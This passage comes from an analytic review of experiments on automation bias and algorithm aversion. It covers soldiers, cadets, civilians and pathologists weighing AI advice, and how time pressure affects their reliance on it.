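They also speculate that demanding and threatening situations make people more likely to see a machine as a humanlike teammate and to trust it. That may be so, but their data don't test it, and at least one experiment that compared scenarios with different stakes suggests the opposite. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of that experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were especially averse to algorithmic advice when collateral damage was high.

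### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a much larger and more varied group: about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They first had five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. Then, in each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

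An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. In some rounds no adviser was available and the first answer stood. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description, so giving more weight to the well-tested adviser was sensible but did not help.

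On average, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This is far below the rates in the drone experiment, but it covers all advice, whereas those rates cover only disagreements. If the advice was right about half the time, it contradicted about half of all first answers, so the switching rate on disagreements can't have been much above 46%. It was lower if some people also switched after the adviser agreed with them.

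The adviser's credentials had a small effect. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points when it was an algorithm and 1.6 points when it was human. People switched more often for the human when advisers were well tested and for the algorithm when they were still in testing, so the results don't show a general preference for machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards, and consider even a half-finished algorithm better than a half-trained analyst.

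A participant's own ability mattered more. Those who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched more than 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Switching also rose by 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds when the adviser was an algorithm. This increase may not be due to haste, because the harder rounds changed how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as the time allowed, and they always came last, when people may have been tired.

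Horowitz and Kahn mostly measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues later looked at the younger, university-educated respondents in the easier rounds. These respondents rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 45.1% of the trials on which it contradicted them, and followed its wrong advice in 9%. Part of the reason may be that people stick to their first answer, which would look the same in the data as distrust of algorithms.

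### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known claim is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted. The middle group would show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

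Each respondent received a background score between 0 and 1, based on familiarity with AI, experience using it or writing code, and two quiz questions. The quiz carried only a fifth of the weight because just 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions correctly.

In their statistical model, the chance of switching after an algorithm's advice is 20% at the lowest score, peaks at 25% and drops to 16% at the highest. The curve's bend is statistically significant, as expected with so many answers, but it is small, and the falling part is based on fairly few people. The model's coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, while three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most people are on the rising side. For a typical respondent, the model gives a chance of about 23%, less than two percentage points below the peak.

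The fall to 16% is outside the range of the data. It corresponds to a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86, for which the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. A simple plot of the averages also puts the peak at a lower score than the model does, close to the average respondent's. The evidence supports a mild hump, but it is too weak to predict an individual officer's reliance on software from her knowledge of AI.

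However, people who switch their answers at similar rates can differ greatly in judgement, and Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that they do here. Among people who had done badly during practice, they examined cases where an algorithm's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Only about 50% of these switches were improvements among people with little background in AI, the share expected by chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

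That difference is larger than any in the curve, and it bears more directly on whether a person can be a check. But it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would produce the same improvement. Respondents already differed in their knowledge of AI, and those who score well on such questions may also learn faster or have paid more attention to the survey.

### From civilians to operators

There is reason to expect military operators to perform differently from the ordinary adults Horowitz and Kahn surveyed. Horowitz and Kahn defend their sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in the field, and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from the public. But their respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so most had barely learned the task when the test began. Military operators would presumably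 do better, and the survey found that more skilled people switch their answers less. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested also followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that they used it to create a sense of grave stakes. They say later studies should recruit soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

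A more serious limitation, for the question of whether a human can be a check, is that participants often had no evidence to check the advice against. In the drone experiment, the symbol had gone before the robot gave its opinion. Participants could think for as long as they liked, but they had only their memory of a picture shown for 0.65 seconds. An officer with drone video can use a few extra seconds to look at the truck again. The aircraft task had a deadline, but in its harder rounds one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so respondents could not verify the advice in those rounds either.

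The result also depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Holbrook and colleagues piloted their pictures so that participants would be unsure of their answers but not just guessing. More confident participants resisted the robot more, so clearer pictures would probably have produced less switching. The two-thirds figure comes from one deliberately uncertain task and is not a valid estimate of how often officers accept bad recommendations.

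The lack of feedback is easier to defend. Holbrook and colleagues left it out on purpose, because people who make grave decisions often don't know at the time whether they are right. They add that even later checks may be biased, as when an army assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Love and colleagues note, however, that in studies, participants who learn the true answers trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. With feedback, participants would probably have noticed eventually that the robot was random, though 12 trials might not have been enough.

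The aircraft results are also getting old, since the survey dates from 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that a new survey would give similar results because most people still know little about AI. But the curve depends on a score that includes experience of using AI. That experience has surely grown since 2022, so the typical respondent may now be at a different point on the curve.

No other group appears to have published a direct replication of the drone experiment. Holbrook's laboratory has moved on to studying emergencies such as fires and shootings in virtual reality. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory, he reports that over half of the participants in one study delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. According to the profile, people were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, whereas appearance had only a tiny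 effect in the drone experiment. The profile gives too little detail to tell whether the robots or the situations explain the difference.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) and *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) also use a drone but give participants a different task. Participants fly over a virtual landscape while an AI marks each object on the ground with a red sight for a target or a blue one for a non-target. They must press a button before the sight disappears. This is closer to the position of an officer at a screen, because the AI's classification appears before she has formed her own view and she has only a moment to disagree.

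## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate. They compared the cadets with 702 people from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Because both groups did the same task, the comparison is the most direct evidence on whether military people treat an AI adviser differently than civilians do.

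The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The table covers only the easier rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

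The figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians look low partly because they include trials on which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The advice was wrong about half the time, on roughly 260 trials for the cadets and 800 for the civilians. Counting only those trials, the rates are about 8% for the cadets (20 of 260) and 18% for the civilians (143 of 800). The adjusted estimates also use only wrong-advice trials, which is why they are twice as high as the original figures. Adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI hardly changes the result.

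The estimate for cadets is imprecise because it is based on only 20 mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis includes 516 trials, about twice as many as that selection should produce. Each cadet had five easier rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which comes to about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind.

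The analysis seems to include trials on which the AI agreed with the participant. In that case, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and ignored all the wrong advice would score about 50% for "aversion", because she would have no reason to switch when the AI confirmed her answer. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. At that rate, about 200 of the 229 cases counted as their aversion would be right answers that the AI confirmed. For the civilians, who got 52% right in practice, the figure would be about 410 of 718.

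This undermines the paper's conclusions that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians. A rough estimate from the practice scores suggests that the cadets were more willing than the civilians to accept a valid correction, but it is too fragile to rely on. Even a clean count of contradictions couldn't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

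### What made the cadets different

The finding about wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. The cadets took the survey in May 2025 and the civilians in 2022. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly by arguing that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the intervening years. The data cannot show how civilian students would have behaved in 2025. All the cadets also attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

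The cadets' skill at the task could explain much of the difference between the groups, since someone who can reliably tell one wing shape from another has less need of an adviser. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't account for all of the cadets' advantage in skill. However, wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets were presumably right more often, so they had more opportunities to be misled, which makes their low error rate more impressive.

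Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25, but that score did not predict who followed wrong advice after adjusting for the other differences. If education helped, the reason may have been general training in making decisions rather than lessons about AI. Cadets may also have tried harder at a task they expect to face in their careers.

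The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings, since the researchers didn't train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as well tested, compared with 4.6% from those described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Because the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy, the result shows only that cadets respond to claims about testing, although Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign of calibrated trust. Responding to such claims would make cadets easier to mislead if a supplier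 exaggerated its test results.

### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

An officer who recognises a launcher still has to decide whether to attack it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examined that decision in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system in real use for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for participants to assess intelligence on a target from either an AI or human analysts.

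Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeatedly assuming, without data, that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

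Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the gap but not the approval rates, so it doesn't show how often participants rejected the AI's recommendations. The reported result would fit hypothetical approval rates of 95% for strikes based on human intelligence and 88% for those based on the AI's. Participants would then show algorithm aversion relative to the human source but still approve nearly everything the AI proposed. The result would also fit rates of 60% and 30%, in which case participants would be rejecting most of the AI's recommendations.

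The absence of automation bias also needs careful interpretation, because a direct test requires some recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong. Neither Shereshevsky's summary nor the abstract that Schneier reproduces mentions any such recommendations or a time limit. They describe a comparison between two sources of intelligence, which can show that military personnel don't defer to an AI more than to a colleague. That doesn't establish how many bad recommendations they would catch, because an officer could distrust the AI slightly and still miss all its mistakes.

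The participants may not have been wrong to favour human intelligence. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, and she requires 80% confidence for a strike on an empty field and 88% for one beside a block of flats. She would approve both recommendations in the field but only the human one beside the flats. The Israeli pattern could therefore arise without any special prejudice against machines in grave cases. Whether her behaviour is a mistake depends on whether the AI is really less accurate than the analysts.

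Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the sources. The wording in the abstract is more cautious, according to which "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Whether closing the gap is good or harmful depends on whether the AI's recommendations are as sound as the analysts'.

The study's sample of 2,015 participants is large enough, and its results give good reason to doubt that soldiers automatically favour machines. Shereshevsky himself stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. It would be premature to base policy on the assumption that officers either resist AI or obey it.

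### Labels on a gunner's screen

The captain in the opening example sees a label on her video from the start. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each cadet played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other.

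Cadets aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or held fire until the video ended. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the right decision was to shoot a person with a weapon and not to shoot a person with a camera or phone. A third of the videos had correct labels imitating those of commercial image-recognition software, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none.

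The labels made no detectable difference among the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. Again they found no statistically significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Clear video (54 cadets) | Blurred video (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
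| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average out to its totals for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both sets.)

The study found no clear effect of correct labels on accuracy, but it was too small to rule one out. With blurred video, cadets did best when the labels were wrong, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the figures. Each percentage in the blurred-video column comes from only 108 decisions. If the decisions are treated as independent, correct labels could have raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points compared with incorrect ones, or lowered it by up to 15. With clear video, the range runs from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 5.

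Either round of the Australian study was big enough to reveal a very large effect, such as the 21-point gap between right and wrong advice in Strickland and colleagues' experiment. A gap of 5 points would probably have been missed, though it would matter a great deal, since it would mean one extra wrongful shot in every 20 decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, the researchers would have needed about 1,250 decisions with each kind of label, or more than 300 cadets.

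The labels were also worthless, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. They were wrong in half of the clips that had them, so it was sensible for cadets to ignore them. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers suggest making the labels right 80% of the time in later experiments to test whether people can use an imperfect but helpful system.

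In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss other possible reasons for the result. The briefing had warned cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them from the start. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information, especially from an unfamiliar source. Dobos and colleagues say it would be hasty to conclude that such labels will have no effect in battle.

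The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets mistook it for a weapon. When a person in military clothing has an incorrect label, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person holds the rifle, but only 32% if they hold the camera, even on clear video. About two-thirds of cadets would therefore shoot the person with the camera. Blurring the video reduced the chance of a correct decision with the camera to 20%. Cadets remained confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong.

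Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to fire. They report that cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures are incompatible with the camera result as described. The figures fit that result well if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of shots were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone, and the cadets were too ready to fire.

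The researchers present the null result as applying to straightforward situations in which people feel confident in their own perception. The cadets were confident and judged independently of the machine, but they were usually wrong on the camera clips. A trustworthy label reading "camera" could have prevented many of those mistakes.

### What senior officers say they trust

The most experienced participants in this group of studies never had to accept or reject a recommendation. Lushenko (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a product or policy to measure how much each affects people's opinion of it.

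Officers read about the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which differed in features such as purpose, precision, human control and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko converted their ratings from a five-point scale to a range from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about 1.2 points on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. Officers also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so less automation did not always mean more trust. Whether allies or adversaries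 used the same technology made no clear difference.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The officers do have considered opinions about which systems deserve trust. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But such opinions are weak evidence of how an officer will respond to a particular recommendation. The captain might rate full autonomy low in a survey and still press accept at dusk because she has no better information.

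The survey also gave officers information that they would lack in practice. Each description stated how many civilians the technology would kill, whereas the captain has only the software's estimate, which may be wrong. Distrusting a system because it is known to kill 200 civilians takes a different ability from noticing that a system has wrongly predicted no civilian deaths.

The evidence for general scepticism is also mixed. Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify* that service members question the merits of working in teams with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Yet the average ratings in his conjoint experiment were mostly between 0.58 and 0.70, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. Of the averages he discusses, only the one for the version with the most civilian deaths was below the midpoint, at 0.47. He acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce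 the strains of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

### Why these results differ from those with civilians

Civilians appear more deferential than soldiers partly because the experiments used different measures. The students in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment changed their answers in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them, whereas the West Point cadets followed wrong advice on 3.9% of trials. These percentages have different denominators, and the first includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

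A fairer comparison counts how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, out of all trials with advice. The students began with 72% of their answers right, the robot disputed half of those, and they abandoned about 53% of the disputed ones, which comes to 19 in every 100 trials. The rate was 9 in 100 for civilians in the aircraft task and 4 in 100 for the cadets. The students were therefore about five times as likely as the cadets to make this mistake, a smaller gap than the fifteenfold difference in the headline figures.

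The same comparison suggests that the task matters about as much as military status. Civilians in the easier aircraft rounds had roughly half the error rate of civilians in the drone task. Cadets in the aircraft task had roughly half the error rate of civilians in that task, though some of this difference may reflect the cadets' skill and the three years between the surveys.

Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between tasks. Participants in the drone experiment had only a faint memory to check the robot's advice against. The easier aircraft rounds showed enough of the plane for a careful person to identify it, and the Australian clips showed the person and the label on the screen together. The Australian labels were as worthless as the robot's advice, but the cadets could see some of the errors for themselves and stopped following the labels. An officer who receives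 a name from a database, with no picture or independent report, is in a position closer to that of the drone participants than to that of the Australian cadets, whatever her training.

The West Point cadets, like the participants in the drone experiment, never learned which advice was wrong, so feedback can't explain why they resisted it. Possible explanations include skill, caution and a belief that AI is often inaccurate. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

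An officer may agree that a truck is a launcher and still refuse to attack it because of a nearby village. When software recommends a strike, officers may refuse because they are reluctant to kill or because they distrust the machine, and a low approval rate doesn't show which. The Israeli researchers addressed this by comparing responses to recommendations from the AI and from human intelligence officers, since reluctance to kill should affect both. They could separate the motives further by having the AI advise against some strikes. A soldier who distrusts machines should then be less inclined to hold fire on the AI's advice than on a colleague's, while a soldier who wants to avoid killing should welcome that advice from either.

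The stakes were imaginary in all of these studies. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing the survey, however well they did. A participant who refuses a strike in an experiment doesn't have to answer to a commander if the launcher fires an hour later. That probably makes refusal easier than it would be in a headquarters, so the studies may understate deference. Real danger to civilians could have the opposite effect by making officers examine the evidence more closely. The Israeli result is consistent with that, but it comes from choices made on a replica screen, which are very different from a decision to kill someone.

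The military participants also differed widely in experience. Only 4 of the 81 Australian cadets had combat experience, and the West Point participants were still students. The officers with decades of service were in Lushenko's study, and they only rated descriptions. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers, because age and experience could increase or reduce automation bias.

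These studies provide the least evidence about time pressure. The aircraft task had no unhurried version with equally clear images for comparison. Australian cadets had about 20 seconds to watch one person, and some complained that the clips felt too long. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the ample time may have made the labels less influential than they would have been in an emergency. The captain, by contrast, has 40 seconds to look at the truck, check for civilians and decide whether the strike is lawful, and she may have another recommendation waiting.

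## Experiments that vary the time allowed

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to vary the time allowed and hold the rest of the task constant. The aircraft task doesn't isolate that effect, because its harder rounds also hid more of the plane.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied the time allowed to 28 medical professionals, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated by eye the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which is routine work because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimates came from a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images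 and often wrong on the rest.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Participants were right on their own but wrong after seeing wrong advice in 19 of the 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it, or 7% each. With so few cases, the result is compatible with the countdown raising or lowering the rate by about 4 percentage points.

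An earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports the same 38 cases from the same people, so the two papers describe one experiment.

Average reliance on the AI rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure similar to the weight of advice. Unlike the usual formula, this measure ignores the direction in which people move. Someone who first answers 30%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 20% scores 0.33, despite moving away from the advice. A second analysis, which accounts for direction, gives a similar result. Each extra point in the AI's estimate went with an extra 0.41 points in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The weight of the participant's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Some of that shift may be noise, because a hurried first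 estimate is worse at predicting what the same person will think two weeks later.

The two-week gap also makes the 7% figure doubtful. A pathologist might say 24% in one sitting and 27% in the next, crossing the threshold without any influence from the AI. If the true figure is 24% and the AI also says 27%, the experiment counts this change as automation bias. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

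Reliance fell with professional experience. In the researchers' model, people with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than people with under five, though only two participants were in the under-five group.

### How errors can grow without becoming more frequent

When wrong advice led pathologists into error, their final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The number of errors can stay the same while their size grows, because answers are counted as right or wrong only by which side of 25% they fall on. Suppose a sample is 20% tumour, and a pathologist working alone estimates it correctly, but the AI estimates 60%. If she moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate, she ends at 36%. If time pressure makes her move 60% of the way, she ends at 44%. Each answer counts as one error, but the first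 is off by 16 points and the second by 24.

This explains only part of the difference. Average reliance in these cases rose by about an eighth, from 0.58 without the countdown to 0.65 with it, while the errors grew by more than two-fifths. The AI may have been further from the truth in the hurried cases. The difference may also be chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from errors 4 points smaller under the countdown to errors 21 points larger. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but 38 cases with widely varying results are only suggestive evidence of this.

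If the effect is real, it matters most for numerical judgements such as the expected number of civilian deaths. Suppose an officer must refer a strike to her superiors if she expects more than 10 deaths. On her own she would have expected 12, but the software estimates 2. If she moves 30% of the way towards its estimate, she expects 9 deaths, and if she moves 60% of the way, she expects 6. She no longer has to refer the strike in either case, but in the second she decides on it expecting half as many deaths as she would have without the software.

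### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect on how often people follow bad advice. Online participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using rules and symptoms shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it.

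In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. About half saw two clocks, one counting down the 20 minutes and the other counting down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but there was no penalty for taking longer. Both groups therefore had the same amount of time, and only the clocks differed. Among people who saw the advice first, those with clocks spent 41 seconds on each alien and those without spent 76 seconds. A countdown on an officer's screen might also make her decide faster than the situation requires.

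| Final answer matched inferior or wrong advice | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |

Only the increase in the top row is statistically significant. That row is also closer to the captain's situation, since she too sees the advice first. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice matched bad advice less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored only slightly higher (76% against 74%).

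These figures probably overstate deference, because they include people who would have chosen the same medicine without the AI. Half of these recommendations were for an acceptable medicine, and a person in a hurry may choose the first one that fits the rules. This could explain part of the rise from 41% to 59%.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice first matched bad advice 51% of the time without clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference. One reason is that people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared. If officers do the same, one who has learned the job at forty seconds per target may not use an extra minute when she has it.

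People also differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI. The researchers split participants into halves by how often they matched bad advice, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. Under time pressure, the less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The more reliant half beat people without AI but did no better than the AI alone, so their review added no detectable benefit. These results held when the researchers sorted people on the first half of the session and scored them on the second, so they did not arise only because people were sorted by their mistakes. Personality questionnaires predicted the groups only weakly, so an army would probably have to watch officers at work to find out which group each belongs to.

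### Which answer a deadline favours

Work on older automated aids had already linked time pressure to reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of high or low reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when its reliability was high and worsened it when its reliability was low. The researchers suggest that time pressure might therefore help people who neglect a very good aid. That fits the model of hurried choice, in which a rushed captain would do better to accept everything from software that is right nine times in ten. But commanders would need to know that the software is reliable where and when it is being used, and a deadline gives the captain less chance to discover that it isn't.

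In other experiments, time pressure did not increase people's reliance on AI, or reduced it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and the time they had to settle on a final one. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem varied by task. By contrast, Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time helped people rely less on an AI's recommendation and more on their own knowledge.

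These results are compatible if running out of time tends to leave the existing answer in place. A person who has already committed to an answer must act to adopt the AI's, so her own stands if time runs out. If the AI's answer came first, she must act to reject it, and it stands if she doesn't do so in time. This is only one possible explanation, and it doesn't fit every result. In the alien puzzles, people who answered first followed bad advice slightly more often when the clocks were running, although the clocks didn't cut them off.

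Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as accepting an AI's answer with little or no thought of one's own. In their experiments, they gave people seven puzzles in which an obvious answer comes to mind and is wrong. (In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Participants could open a chat with an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, each with a short explanation.

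In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who opened the chat and received a wrong answer gave that answer 80% of the time. This exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have thought of that obvious answer themselves, so scores are a better guide. People got 46% of the puzzles right without the assistant, 71% when it was set to be right, and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was nevertheless higher with the assistant (77%) than without it (65%).

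The second experiment compared 228 people who had 30 seconds per puzzle with 257 who had no limit. The deadline did not increase reliance by any measure.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a wrong answer after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed a right answer after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |

Participants had to open the chat, ask the assistant and read its reply before the countdown ended, so some of those who failed to give the right answer had probably run out of time. The captain spends no time fetching the recommendation, which makes her position closer to that of the pathologists and of the alien doctors who saw the advice first.

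Payment and feedback together had a much larger effect than the time limit. In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that received neither payment nor feedback. The design can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

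### Whether AI help makes up for lost time

People are usually less accurate when hurried, and an AI's advice can recover some of the loss. Three of the experiments measured this loss both with and without AI. Each cell gives the unhurried figure, then the hurried one.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, average error in percentage points | 13.6, then 15.3 | 11.7, then 12.2 |
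| Alien puzzles, average score (advice shown first) | 66%, then 51% | 77%, then 74% |
| Reasoning puzzles, correct answers | 47%, then 33% | 52%, then 39% |

The benefit of AI was largest in the alien puzzles, where people with AI lost 3 points under time pressure and people without it lost 15. The 15-point loss is uncertain because the group without AI was small, and because people without AI lost nothing when timed in the experiment with alternating blocks. The pathologists also lost less with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

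In the reasoning puzzles, time pressure lowered scores by about 14 points without the assistant and 13 with it, so on average the AI offset almost none of that loss. Shaw and Nave still describe the AI as a buffer against time pressure, because hurried people who frequently used it got 71% of the puzzles right when its answers were right. When its answers were wrong, they got 12% right. These people chose to use it frequently, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

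The accuracy of the advice probably explains much of the contrast. The AI in the alien puzzles would have scored 70% on its own, whereas the assistant in the reasoning puzzles was wrong half the time.

Whether advice comes before or after a person's own assessment may also matter. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. According to *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In the alien puzzles, scores fell by 3 points whether the advice came first or second. But people spent 40 seconds or more on each puzzle, which gave them more chance to check advice that came first than 4.5 seconds would.

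People can keep a good average score while becoming a weaker check on the software. In the alien puzzles, hurried people who saw the advice first scored almost as well as unhurried ones, but they avoided only 41% of the inferior or wrong recommendations, compared with 59% for the unhurried. This barely affected the score because only 40% of the recommendations were bad, and half of those still earned half marks. An army that tracked only overall accuracy could conclude that its officers cope well with a forty-second limit, even if they were stopping fewer of the software's mistakes.

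### Deadlines, workload, stress and fatigue

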